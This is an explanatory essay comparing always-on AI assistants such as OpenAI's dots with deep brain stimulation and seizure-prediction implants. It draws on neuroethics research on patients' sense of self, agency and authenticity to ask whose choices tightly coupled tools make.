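# Tightly Coupled AI Assistants and User Agency: What Brain Implants Show About Whose Choices Are Being Made

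## What are these implants and assistants, and what makes a coupling tight?

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) delivers current to a chosen region of the brain through implanted electrodes. Neurologists use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and researchers are testing it for depression, addiction and other psychiatric conditions. Over roughly two decades, some people with DBS and related implants have reported doubts about whether a mood, movement or decision was really theirs, while others have reported feeling more themselves. AI assistants now raise a similar question for people without implants. These assistants are general-purpose systems built on language models, as ChatGPT is, and they answer questions, draft text, give advice and may act for their users. The newest ones retain information about their users, run around the clock and start tasks without being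 asked.

### Three kinds of implant

To fit a DBS system, surgeons place thin electrodes in the target region and connect them under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually below the collarbone. In a person with Parkinson's disease, DBS can steady a hand enough to carry a cup of coffee. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, 2025) lists American approvals for essential tremor in 1997, Parkinson's disease in 2002 and dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions) in 2003. Obsessive-compulsive disorder is the only psychiatric condition on its list, and DBS for depression is still in trials. Exactly why DBS works is still unknown. An older view held that the current simply inhibits faulty activity. According to newer theories, it breaks up abnormal rhythms and restores communication across a whole circuit.

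Clinicians choose the settings, such as the strength and rate of the pulses, and adjust them over a series of visits. Patients typically get a handheld controller that lets them switch the stimulation off or change it within limits the clinician has set. Between adjustments, a conventional device delivers the same current whatever the patient is doing. The settings can affect mood as well as movement. Stimulating one part of the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease, can bring on a spell of hypomania (abnormally raised mood and energy). According to Sremic and colleagues, clinicians can usually manage this by changing the settings.

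A closed-loop device measures brain activity and adjusts its own stimulation without asking the user each time. In epilepsy, such an implant can detect the electrical pattern of a seizure as it starts and respond with a brief burst of current, sometimes before the person notices anything. Mood is harder to treat this way because engineers first have to find a measurable signal that rises and falls with it. Some designs use machine learning to interpret the recordings. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI-driven device may interfere with a user's mind in ways that nobody foresaw and that the user therefore didn't consent to.

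An advisory implant reads brain activity and informs the user, but does not stimulate the brain. Someone with epilepsy might get a warning that a seizure is likely in the next few hours, and then decide whether to take medication, put off a bath or ask a friend to drive. In a closed-loop device, by contrast, the software acts before the user can decide what to do.

### What an always-on assistant does in late 2026

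OpenAI's dots are a current example. The company launched these personal AI agents on September 29, 2026, and extended them to its cheaper Plus subscription worldwide on December 2. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* placed OpenAI among a growing number of companies offering virtual assistants. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put its weekly users at 1.2 billion, though most of them do not have a dot.

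Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. People reach it through ChatGPT, text message, voice or workplace tools such as Slack, and *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it carries context between them. ChatGPT's memory has also become more durable. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that revises what ChatGPT has stored about a person over time, first to paying users in the United States and then to free users.

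The larger change is that dots "find ways to help before you ask", according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In one of its examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), a simpler form arrived in August, when paying users could have a new email or Slack message trigger a task, such as drafting next steps after a client sends feedback. The journalist Sabrina Ortiz, who had been sceptical of such agents, set up a dot and began receiving useful observations without typing anything further, though this is only one reporter's experience.

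Dots can also take actions, such as scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), the December release also let them sign in to websites through a password manager and, in the United States, complete purchases with the user's approval. A new activity view lets people stop or redirect a dot's background work. The user sets goals and defines what a dot may do alone, and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before the agent acts. Approval therefore depends partly on settings, much as it does with a stimulator, but with a dot the user chooses them.

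Fully ambient access was still a plan at the start of December. IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026) reports an August interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an assistant that would follow a user's screen, meetings and calls. He said it could appear within six months. It might suggest improvements to a sales email while the user was still typing. Altman said that users would control what it could access and that it would not make decisions for them.

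### AI extenders and the removal criterion

OpenAI's September launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, has a section headed "Dots are an extension of you". The Japanese edition, *dots のご紹介* (2026), uses a word for a person's double or other self. This is marketing, but the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended something close to it as a literal claim in 1998. They argued that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if it is constantly present, easy to consult and reliable, because it then does a job the brain would otherwise do.

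Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, applied the idea to AI. They define a cognitive extender as an external physical or virtual element coupled to a person to enable or improve thinking. The definition also requires that "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when the element is absent. An AI extender is a tightly coupled extender that uses machine learning or similar techniques.

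The last clause of the definition gives a test, the removal criterion. Suppose an analyst needs five hours to write a type of report alone and two hours with an assistant. A year later, the assistant is removed. If the report takes five hours again, the whole benefit is gone, and the assistant was an extender. If it takes seven, the analyst is slower than before using the assistant, which is what Hernández-Orallo and Vold mean by atrophy. If it takes three, the analyst has learned something from the assistant, and to that extent the skill has become internal.

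Their notation distinguishes the cases. A[E] is a person A extended by a tool E, A + E is the two working as collaborators, and A ← E is the person replaced by the system. A[∅] is the extended person with the tool gone, the case that worries them most on safety. They recommend that certifiers test an extender when it changes or stops working, as well as while it runs.

Taken strictly, the definition leaves out much of what matters here. Hernández-Orallo and Vold exclude drugs and other neural interventions, which change the brain instead of moving part of the thinking outside it, so brain implants are not extenders. They also exclude tasks that a user hands over completely, because they consider the tool's lack of autonomy crucial. Software extends a translator who works back and forth with it, giving it the easy sentences and correcting its mistakes, but someone who submits a whole novel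 and collects the result has outsourced the job. By this standard, a dot extends its user when it suggests wording as they write, but not when it pursues a refund overnight.

The removal criterion still applies after both exclusions, since one can ask what the user of an implant, a writing aid or an autonomous agent can no longer do without it. A coupling is tight when a device or assistant has become so integrated into a person's thinking that removing it takes away abilities the person has come to use. Tightness is a matter of degree, and nobody has proposed a threshold. Because the test can be applied only after removal, anyone judging a coupling before then has to rely on features that tend to tighten it.

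Availability is the most obvious feature of a tight coupling, and was already among Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Speed matters because advice that arrives mid-sentence can become part of the user's reasoning, rather than something to read and judge later. Personalisation also tightens the coupling, because the system adapts to its user. Hernández-Orallo and Vold imagine an extender that learns which words a person tends to use before making a strong argument, and then suggests those words. They also warn that companies' interest in profit and people's liking for mental shortcuts could make the extensions grow faster than the user's gains from them, until the user loses control.

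An assistant that acts unprompted becomes a larger part of the user's day, because the user no longer has to decide to consult it. But the more it finishes alone, the less of the user's own thinking is in the result, and the closer this comes to outsourcing. The last of these features is low visibility. A tool that works reliably can drop out of its user's attention, as a pen does for someone writing. That is the aim for a prosthetic arm, but it is more troubling for a tool that makes suggestions, because a person who no longer notices a suggestion is unlikely to question it.

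### Agency, autonomy and related terms

People who study implants have sometimes described the same patient in different terms. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* mentions a case that the philosophers Kraemer and Glannon both analysed, Kraemer as a matter of authenticity and Glannon as a matter of autonomy. It adds that a patient may use "autonomy" to mean independence while the interviewer means self-determination. An invented example can help distinguish the terms.

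Ines's brother emails to ask whether their father can stay with her over the winter. Before she opens it, her assistant drafts an affectionate refusal that mentions how busy she is at work. She reads the draft on the bus, thinks it sounds fine, and presses send.

Agency is the capacity to act on one's own intentions. Ines had it, since she could have rewritten the draft or deleted it. The sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who acts. Hers might be strong, if she feels that she answered her brother, or faint, if she feels only that she let an answer go out. A person can have either the capacity or the feeling without the other.

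Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. If Ines would have sent a draft that said yes just as readily as the one she sent, it is hard to say that her values determined her answer, even though she would have acted intentionally either way. Autonomy requires at least agency, but philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

Authenticity is the fit between a desire, judgment or act and the person's own character and values. A refusal might be in character for Ines, or it might surprise everyone who knows her. Authorship means being the source of a choice or a piece of work, and being able to own it, explain it and answer for it. Ines's authorship is tested when her brother phones to ask why work is so busy. Responsibility concerns who may rightly be praised or blamed. Ines can hardly blame the software for the refusal, since she read it and sent it. She could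 be responsible for the message while being only partly its author.

### The Agency Map

The best-developed attempt to connect such terms comes from the study of implants. In 2021, Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues argued in *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* that ethicists treated responsibility, privacy, authenticity and trust as separate topics, although for a person with a device they are parts of one experience. Their Agency Map puts the agent in the middle of four quadrants and pairs each dimension with an ability the agent needs.

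| Dimension | What the agent does | In Ines's case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Exercises intentional control over an action | Did she decide on the refusal, or let it through? |
| Privacy | Negotiates others' access to information, decisions and body | Did she agree to have family emails read? |
| Authenticity | Connects past, present and future self | Can she recognise herself in the reply? |
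| Trust | Relies on her own reading of the feedback she gets | Does she still trust her own view of how busy she is? |

Schönau and colleagues deliberately leave autonomy off the map. They regard agency as more basic, because a device can change a person's capacity to act before anyone asks whether the action was self-governed.

The connections are easiest to see in one of their fictional cases. Armando has lost his speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, and an implant turns his brain activity into a few dozen words and concepts. A friend, Sam, visits when Armando does not want company. Armando considers "friend" and "leave", decides against them, and chooses "TV" and "sit". The device outputs "leave" and "friend" anyway. This loss of control makes it unclear whether Armando is to blame for hurting Sam. It also exposes a thought he had chosen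 to keep private, makes him seem like someone who says hurtful things aloud, and leaves him wondering whether he can trust himself to think freely while the device is on.

Ines's situation is nearly the reverse of Armando's. His implant sent words he had formed but rejected, whereas she accepted words that her assistant had come up with. Schönau and colleagues note that a device may act on a brain signal before the person has endorsed it, and that the person may later believe they intended the action. Ines could similarly come to remember the refusal as something she had already decided.

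In another of their cases, a treatment moves the problem from one quadrant to another. Cora, also fictional, receives a closed-loop stimulator for severe depression, hoping to become her old self again. At a funeral, the device detects a pattern of activity and increases the stimulation, and she does not feel sad. She then has to work out whether this is because of the device or because she cared little for the person who died. She might also come to leave the management of her condition entirely to the device, because it adapts automatically.

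Trust is the dimension that must be broadened most to apply to an assistant. *The Development of Self-Trust in DBS Patients* (Walton, 2021), a published reply to the map, observed that its discussion of trust covers only sensory feedback in brain-computer interfaces, such as whether the user of a robotic hand can trust the sensations that seem to come from it. Ines's assistant gives her a description of her own life rather than artificial sensations. It describes her as too busy to have her father to stay, and the self-trust at stake is her confidence in judging whether that is true.

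## What did brain stimulation do to patients' sense that their choices were their own?

In 2006, Schüpbach, Agid and colleagues described 29 people with Parkinson's disease whom they had interviewed repeatedly about life with deep brain stimulation. Many had done well on clinical measures, but 19 of the 29 reported feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues write in *Becoming more oneself?* (2017) that this result has played a large part in the ethical debate, though their own interviews with psychiatric patients mostly found the opposite.

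Interviewers in this field have usually asked patients about themselves rather than about particular decisions. So the evidence about choice comes mainly from episodes the patients described, such as a long walk, an uncharacteristic purchase or a quarrel with an old friend.

### Feeling restored

De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people in Amsterdam with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that drugs and therapy had failed to relieve. People with OCD have intrusive thoughts, or feel driven to repeat acts such as washing and checking even when they know the acts are excessive. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, between six months and seven and a half years before the interviews. The interviewer asked whether people felt, thought or acted differently, and whether they had changed as a person, without defining personality for them.

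Thirteen patients said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed, and one said she felt less herself. A woman the researchers call Lea said that compulsions used to rule her life, with her somewhere behind them. She still had some compulsions, but felt she was now in the foreground and partly in charge again. In an earlier paper on the same group, *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015) quoted another patient's description of a compulsion: "You're actually doing something against your own will." These patients had lost choices to their illness long before they received implants, and many felt that treatment had given some back.

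The wording of the question mattered a good deal. Some of the 13 said they had become a completely different person and others said they were the same person as ever, but both groups meant much the same thing, that this was who they were without OCD. Most had changed in how they behaved, by speaking up or joining in, but not in their convictions. A yes-or-no question can miss this, as De Haan and colleagues say in criticizing a study by Lewis and colleagues, who asked 27 people with Parkinson's disease whether DBS had changed their personality. Lewis's team apparently asked for details only from the six who said yes.

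Becoming more oneself was not always pleasant. Janet, another of the Amsterdam patients, had started giving her opinion plainly and had lost friends over it. She was also less interested in other people and no longer rushed to help them. She disliked this and wondered whether it was still her, but on balance she thought it was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. Her case shows that a patient can see a change as her own and still not welcome it.

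The rate of 13 out of 18 is not a reliable guide to other groups of patients, because the researchers picked people for the variety of their experiences and therapists sometimes recommended patients who were good at expressing themselves. The hospital's standard DBS treatment also included cognitive behavioural therapy, so the improvement did not come from stimulation alone. The only patient who noticed no change at all had also benefited least.

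### Feeling estranged

*I Miss Being Me* (Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, 2017) describes interviews, averaging 45 minutes, with 17 Australians who had received deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease one to six years earlier. Eight reported some self-estrangement, often intermittent. Four reported none, and the researchers could not classify the other five.

Patient 04, a woman in her fifties, was the worst affected. She developed mania after the operation and attempted suicide. "I can't be the real me anymore", she said. Her children told her they did not recognise her, because she was so impulsive and kept changing her mind. Nine days after the operation, she had walked ten kilometres to an appointment and bought a backless dress on the way, unlike anything she usually wore. Gilbert and colleagues call her experience deteriorative estrangement and associate it with a loss of control.

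They found what they call restorative estrangement more often than the other kind, though they give no count of either. In restorative estrangement, people felt their abilities return, sometimes beyond what their bodies could do. Patient 09 felt so strong and confident that she tried to move a pool table. She ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair. She accepted that she was at fault, but she also blamed the stimulator for making her feel so good. DBS had let Patient 13 return almost to the person he was before, yet during bouts of uncontrollable emotion he felt that he had lost his true self.

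The most widely repeated finding is that patients' estrangement was related to their earlier attitude to their illness. The four who did not see Parkinson's disease as an intrusion on their lives reported no estrangement, while eight of the 13 who did see it that way became estranged. One man in the first group said that the disease was part of him and that DBS had not changed who he was. Someone who has spent years contrasting the illness with a "real me" may plausibly go on making that comparison after surgery.

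The sample is small, however. If the eight estranged patients had been a random draw from the 17, all four of those patients would have been left out about one time in 19. Gilbert and colleagues also asked about both matters only after the operation, in the same interview, so patients who felt estranged may have remembered their illness as more alien than it had seemed at the time.

The pattern also fits poorly with the Amsterdam results, because OCD had dominated the lives of nearly all those patients and most of them felt more themselves after stimulation. Part of the contrast may come from how the studies labelled patients' experiences. Several of de Haan and colleagues' participants said they were more themselves but still had to get used to themselves, and Gilbert and colleagues might have classed some of them as restoratively estranged.

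### Mania, impulsiveness, sexual desire and apathy

Some changes look more like side effects than like a person adjusting to recovery. In OCD trials, several teams have reported hypomania that usually lasted no more than a few days, and one reported full-blown mania. According to de Haan and colleagues' 2015 paper, both subsided once clinicians adjusted the settings. Stimulation can also increase sexual desire. One woman wanted intercourse all the time and felt "as if there was someone standing next to me who has this". After her therapist changed the settings, she said, "now it's me again". Even so, she was the only participant who felt less herself overall, because she had become short-tempered and could no longer do as many things at once.

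*Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) lists hypersexuality and increased apathy among the changes in people with Parkinson's disease. Schüpbach and colleagues had linked the feeling of strangeness to clinically significant apathy in some of their patients. Apathy has received less attention than mania, perhaps because it produces fewer stories, but it affects choice just as directly, since people who want little have few options they care about.

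Medication makes it harder to tell whether stimulation caused a new impulse. Almost 17 per cent of people who take dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease develop compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour, according to research that Gilbert and colleagues cite. Doctors also often change the medication after surgery, so a new impulse could come from the stimulation, the drugs, the disease or some combination of them.

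Patients also do not always notice changes in themselves. Pham and colleagues tested 40 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three months after. Relatives reported that the patients had become worse at thinking ahead before they acted, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged. In Lewis and colleagues' study, about 22 per cent of patients thought they had changed, while about 43 per cent of caregivers thought the patient had. De Haan and colleagues compare this to drunkenness, because drunk people seldom see their condition as a problem at the time. Relatives can also misjudge the change, since a spouse may never have known the patient without the illness and may have liked the quieter person better.

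Pugh reports an argument that mania and similar extremes raise a different kind of concern from ordinary adjustment. The cases support this. Janet could think about her bluntness, argue both sides and reach a view, whereas someone in a manic state may have lost the ability to make such an assessment.

### Self, illness or implant

The psychiatrist John Sadler coined the term self-illness ambiguity for a difficulty many patients have even without a device. Dings (2022) describes it as a struggle over how to see oneself in relation to a diagnosis. A person with depression who does not want to see friends may wonder whether this is a preference or a symptom. An implant adds another possible cause. The resulting doubt can be about a single feeling, the device itself or the patient's whole life story.

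When patients doubt a single feeling, they are asking where it came from. Patient 07 in the Australian study knew that her stimulation was the cause. On a day when clinicians had turned it up, she set off on foot to reach her husband, who was several days' walk away. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me", she said. She could do nothing to stop it, but because she knew the cause, she also knew that somebody could fix it. Drugs, she said, "creep up on you". A sudden change seems to make the cause easier to identify. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2013) quotes patients whose mood lifted as soon as the current came on, one of whom compared it to suddenly being very much in love. A gradual change gives no such clue, and neither would a closed-loop device that adjusted itself without telling the patient. That is why the fictional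 Cora could not tell at the funeral whether her calm was her own.

Patients differed in whether they felt the device was part of them or a foreign object. Three of Schüpbach and colleagues' 29 patients had difficulty accepting it, and one of them overcame this by making an artwork out of her chest X-ray. None of the Amsterdam patients felt alienated by the hardware, and one compared it to an artificial hip. In Australia, Patient 13 said he had charged "myself" up that morning, while Patient 04 hated her implant and wished she could pull it out. Gilbert and colleagues found that absorbing the device into one's self-image may not protect against estrangement, because people who hardly noticed their implants still had episodes of not feeling like themselves.

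The hardest question is whether the changed person fits the patient's life story. A man called Adrian in the Amsterdam study developed OCD at 13 and lived with it for about half a century. By his estimate, DBS removed roughly 95 per cent of his compulsions. He changed completely within minutes of the first successful stimulation, becoming open and spontaneous, and his taste in music shifted from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. Adrian believes that this is the man he would have been without the illness, but he had no adulthood before OCD to compare with. Most patients with Parkinson's disease do remember a healthy adulthood, but the disease goes on changing them after the operation, which complicates the comparison.

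Twelve of the 18 Amsterdam patients had thought about how to tell which changes were their own. Nine compared themselves with the person they had been before OCD. Some asked whether family and friends recognised their old self, and one man's sister told him she saw the cheerful, mischievous boy again. Adrian noticed his father's habits in himself and took them as a sign that they were natural to him. One woman relied on whether the new behaviour felt good. None of these methods is foolproof, and they can lead to different conclusions. Adrian's wife was glad he suffered less, but she felt he was not the man she had married, because he now talked to strangers in shops and missed the signs that he was annoying people.

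Klein and colleagues (2016) held a focus group and telephone interviews with 15 people who had conventional DBS devices, and asked them about closed-loop ones, which would act more independently. According to *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of such research, some expected to express themselves better, while others feared a distortion of their sense of self. Another worry was that other people might hold the device responsible for what its user said or did, which would weaken the user's own sense of being accountable. These were predictions about a hypothetical device, but Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, found reports of a similar doubt among treated patients, who were unsure whether an improvement was their own doing or the machine's.

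### The dispute over personality change

By 2018, philosophers had written a great deal about these cases. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen argued that this literature went further than the evidence supported. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles for signs that deep brain stimulation (DBS) alters personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or the self. They wrote that the idea that it does had become "an unchallenged narrative" in neuroethics, the ethics of brain science. Only 12.5 per cent of the first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link, and the eight primary studies on the question had no control groups.

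They also offered other explanations. Someone who has organised a life and a marriage around a disabling disease may struggle when the disability lifts, which clinicians call the burden of normality. Or the old symptoms may have masked existing psychiatric problems. Agid and colleagues had attributed their patients' troubles to the difficulty of returning to family, social and working life, not directly to altered personality. Later writers often cited the troubles without that explanation.

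Gilbert's position is compatible with the paper on the Australian interviews, which he had led only a year earlier. That paper had already said that DBS alone does not directly cause estrangement, and had pointed to the surgery, changes in medication and the progress of the disease as other possible contributors.

In *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, a reply to critics, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen wrote that if unsubstantiated claims lead people to delay or refuse an implant, the researchers who made those claims bear great responsibility. *Pragmatism and the importance of interdisciplinary teams in investigating personality changes*, a commentary on the 2018 review, also raised concern about unjustified fear.

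Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accepted much of this. They agreed that such changes are relatively rare and that philosophers had probably discussed them so much because they are puzzling. But they argued that some patients do report these changes, and that it matters to those patients whether stimulation causes them directly or recovery does.

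They added that DBS still raises some ethical questions of its own. Patients have to decide more than once whether to continue, and clinicians may find that a patient under stimulation wants something different from what they wanted when they agreed to it. Most drugs wear off between doses, so patients regularly experience life without them. Stimulation is often continuous, so by default patients judge the treatment while it is affecting them.

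### Why trials struggle to find the cause

Since DBS can be switched off, researchers can compare the same patient with and without it. Pugh and colleagues considered what such a comparison might show.

| Stimulation on | Stimulation off | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms no better, but the person changes | The change is absent | Stimulation itself causes the change |
| Symptoms better, and the person does not change | No change | Recovery need not change the person |
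| Symptoms better, and the person changes | The change is absent | Either stimulation or recovery could be the cause |

The last row is the troublesome one, and in existing reports personal changes often do accompany the benefit. When Adrian's clinicians tried other settings, for example, his compulsions returned at once, so he and his wife had to choose between living with the illness and straining their marriage. His tactlessness might come from the stimulation, or from going to parties freely, at retirement age, for the first time since childhood.

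To separate the effects of DBS from the effects of recovery, researchers would need a comparison group that started out equally ill and recovered equally well without DBS. Such people are hard to find because surgeons typically offer DBS only after everything else has failed. Patients who had a small area of brain tissue surgically destroyed instead could in theory form this group. Pugh and colleagues doubt that this would be ethical, since those operations are largely irreversible and, in Parkinson's disease, have done worse than DBS in comparative studies.

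Finer control over the current may help with part of the problem. If stimulation changes a patient because current spreads into neighbouring tissue, clinicians should be able to reduce the change while keeping the benefit. If the change comes from stimulating the intended target, reducing it should also reduce the benefit. The woman whose unwanted sexual desire faded after an adjustment fits the first explanation, though she was one patient outside any controlled comparison. Newer electrodes let clinicians steer the current, which makes it more feasible to test which explanation is right.

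Pugh and colleagues doubt that the cause of these changes has much clinical importance, because patients who qualify for DBS seldom have a comparable alternative. De Haan and colleagues give a reason to think it matters more. If a change is a side effect, clinicians should adjust the stimulator. If it is part of getting used to being well, the patient and family may need support instead. Clinicians who assume that every change is part of getting used to being well risk asking patients to accept a problem caused by their settings. This seems right, but clinicians do not need to settle the causal question in general. Carefully trying different settings will often be enough to guide the next step for one patient.

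### Studies that began before surgery

Most of the interviews took place after the operation, so people had to compare themselves with a self they remembered. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, avoided this by starting before surgery. They recruited consecutive patients whom the Cleveland Clinic had approved for DBS for Parkinson's disease. Each patient first named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Humour, optimism and sociability were among the most common answers. The patient and someone close to them, such as a partner, separately rated how strongly the patient showed those characteristics before surgery and six and twelve months after it.

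Forty-nine pairs completed all three rounds. On average, both patients and partners rated the valued characteristics as stronger. The researchers counted an individual's change as meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores were spread. By patients' own ratings, 23 showed meaningfully more of at least one characteristic at six months and four showed meaningfully less. By their partners' ratings, the counts were 21 and four. The gains were not correlated with improvements in movement, so patients were probably not just rating their relief at being able to walk better.

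This is stronger evidence about frequency than the earlier interviews, and it is reassuring, but it has gaps. There was no comparison group, so patients' hope and the attention they received may account for some of the rise. The question was about losing traits that patients treasured, so it might miss new traits or the loss of traits they hadn't thought to list. A cautious man who didn't list caution, for example, would have nowhere to record losing it. A broader rating of how far patients remained their old selves partly fills this gap. The sample is also too small to estimate the rate of an uncommon harm precisely. Four of 49 patients is about 8 per cent, but the true rate among similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent.

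In one of the smaller before-and-after studies, Thomson and colleagues (2020) followed 11 people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers for nine months. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review of such interview studies, reports that DBS restored some patients to the person they had been before the illness. Personality changed most in patients whose disease was advancing. Patients and caregivers also seemed largely unaware beforehand that personality change was a risk.

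*Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* followed six patients and five caregivers. The patients who benefited felt reconnected with the self they remembered from before the illness, but still far from the person they wanted to be. Patients and caregivers interviewed for *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* likewise described the patients as more themselves and better able to act on their own desires. The paper calls "personality changes" a misleading term for this.

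Recent reviews have moved towards the view that personality and identity changes are less of a problem than earlier writers suggested. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) concludes that such changes are "not the norm" and are typically mild, transient and manageable. Shaw and colleagues accept that earlier writers may have exaggerated the problem, but they do not think anyone can rule out real changes in the sense of self. Their review covered 77 publications over ten years on the ethics of several kinds of brain stimulation. Of these, 65 were commentaries, literature reviews and other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and two contained original quantitative data.

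## What happened when an implant gave only advice, and was then removed?

When a patient changes after DBS, it is hard to tell whether the stimulation or the recovery caused it. In an Australian trial that ran from March 2010 to October 2012, stimulation could not be the cause, because the implant only gave advice. It predicted seizures in people with epilepsy that drugs did not control, and showed the risk on a handheld unit. If it changed how participants saw themselves, it did so through what they learned from it and what they did next, or through the experience of surgery and of taking part in a trial. The device is the closest medical precedent for an AI assistant that gives advice.

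### How the implant worked

Many people with epilepsy spend less than 1 per cent of their time in seizures, but not knowing when the next one will come affects the rest of their waking hours. In *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan (2019) give this as a reason for trying to predict seizures. Their account is partly an insiders' one, because some of them had worked on the system they describe at NeuroVista, the Seattle company it came from.

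Surgeons placed 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a unit in the chest. The chest unit sent its recordings wirelessly to the handheld unit, which the patient had to keep nearby day and night. Software in the handheld unit estimated how likely a seizure was and lit a red light for high risk, white for intermediate or blue for low. The red light came with a beep.

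At first the unit only recorded, until it had captured at least five seizures in a month, each after at least eight hours without one. NeuroVista's engineers had tried more than 5,000 ways of measuring the signal, such as its average strength at one electrode, and had kept 288. For each patient, they picked the few measures that changed before that person's seizures, built a predictor from them, and loaded it onto the handheld unit. Many patients' predictors needed retraining about every four months.

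A light that is red for most of the day will catch most seizures by luck, so the engineers compared each predictor with a random one that was red for the same share of the time. A random predictor that is red 30 per cent of the time should catch roughly 30 per cent of seizures, so one that is red just as often but catches 70 per cent is about 40 percentage points better than chance. To pass, a patient's red light had to do better than chance and catch more than 65 per cent of seizures.

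Surgeons implanted the device in 15 people. They removed one device because a wire under the skin was pulling, and three more because the predictions were not good enough. The other eleven people received advice, but one of them lost the device after a lead was damaged during an operation for an infection. For the ten who reached the four-month assessment, warnings came an average of 114 minutes before a seizure, with a range of five minutes to 16 hours.

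In two patients, every seizure came while the light was red, but each had only three seizures in that period. A predictor that caught 65 per cent of seizures in the long run would catch three out of three more than a quarter of the time. The blue light worked for only five patients, but it was very reliable for them, and four had no seizures while it was on.

The recordings also showed how poorly people knew their own illness. DiLorenzo and colleagues compared them with patients' seizure diaries. One patient had noted about one seizure for every 17 that the implant recorded, while another had noted more than 13 for every one it recorded. So people could learn from the device how ill they were, as well as what to expect in the next few hours.

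### Six accounts of living with it

In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017), six of the 15 people described what the implant had been like, five in person and one by email.

| Patient | Attitude to epilepsy | Sense of control with the implant | Sense of self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It interrupts life | More control, and the confidence to do things such as play cricket | Not changed as a person |
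| 2 | Part of me | More confidence to do unaccustomed things | Saw the effects as a natural consequence |
| 3 | Pretended it did not exist | No control | Felt different from everyone and became depressed |
| 4 | Part of my life | Ignored the signals | The device was not an integral part of the self |
| 5 | Part of me | More confidence in some respects | Did not comment |
| 6 | Opposed to me | More confidence and ability | The device "became me" |

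Four of the six patients gained confidence or control, and for most of them this changed what they felt able to do rather than who they were. Patient 4 carried on as before, which an advisory implant allows. Someone with a stimulator can't disregard the current without switching it off.

The interviews are useful for showing how differently people can respond to the same device, but four out of six is not a success rate. Gilbert had to track people down after the trial and did not reach the last of them until 2015. He has since noticed that he sometimes stops hearing from participants in such trials when their results were poor, according to Christine Kenneally's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021), a magazine article for which she met two of the NeuroVista participants. Two of Gilbert's co-authors had also worked on the trial.

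### Patient 3 and Patient 6

Patient 6 found the device alien at first. It then became a constant presence, which she compared to a teddy bear always within reach at night, and finally she felt it was part of her. "With this device I found myself," she said. Most of the changes she described were practical. She could bake, bathe and shower safely, slept better, and could make decisions without worrying about what might happen next.

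Patient 3 had had seizures since she was sixteen and coped mostly by pretending they did not exist. Her handheld unit was "always beeping and always red". Before the implant she had felt strange only during a seizure, but now she felt strange all the time. She did not want anyone to see the device. She felt she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed in a way she recognised from an earlier depression.

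Hannah Galvin's story closely matches Patient 3's, although Gilbert and his co-authors do not name their interviewees. Galvin had hoped to be a dancer, had her first major seizure at sixteen and joined the trial at 22. In The Star's *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'* (2023), she recalls thinking the unit was broken because the alarm went off so often. In fact, she was having around a hundred small seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known. She came to feel that "there's somebody in my head and it's not me". She told Kenneally that she had complained about the device but felt no one at NeuroVista took her seriously.

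Patient 3 was harmed even though the predictions were accurate for both women. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the harm to a clash between the information and her picture of herself as someone who was not really epileptic. They suggest that researchers may be justified in turning away people who already have self-image difficulties connected with their illness, at least until more is known. But a strict screen might also have excluded Patient 6, the person who gained most. She too had such difficulties, seeing epilepsy as her opponent and blaming it for depression, anguish and years of teasing.

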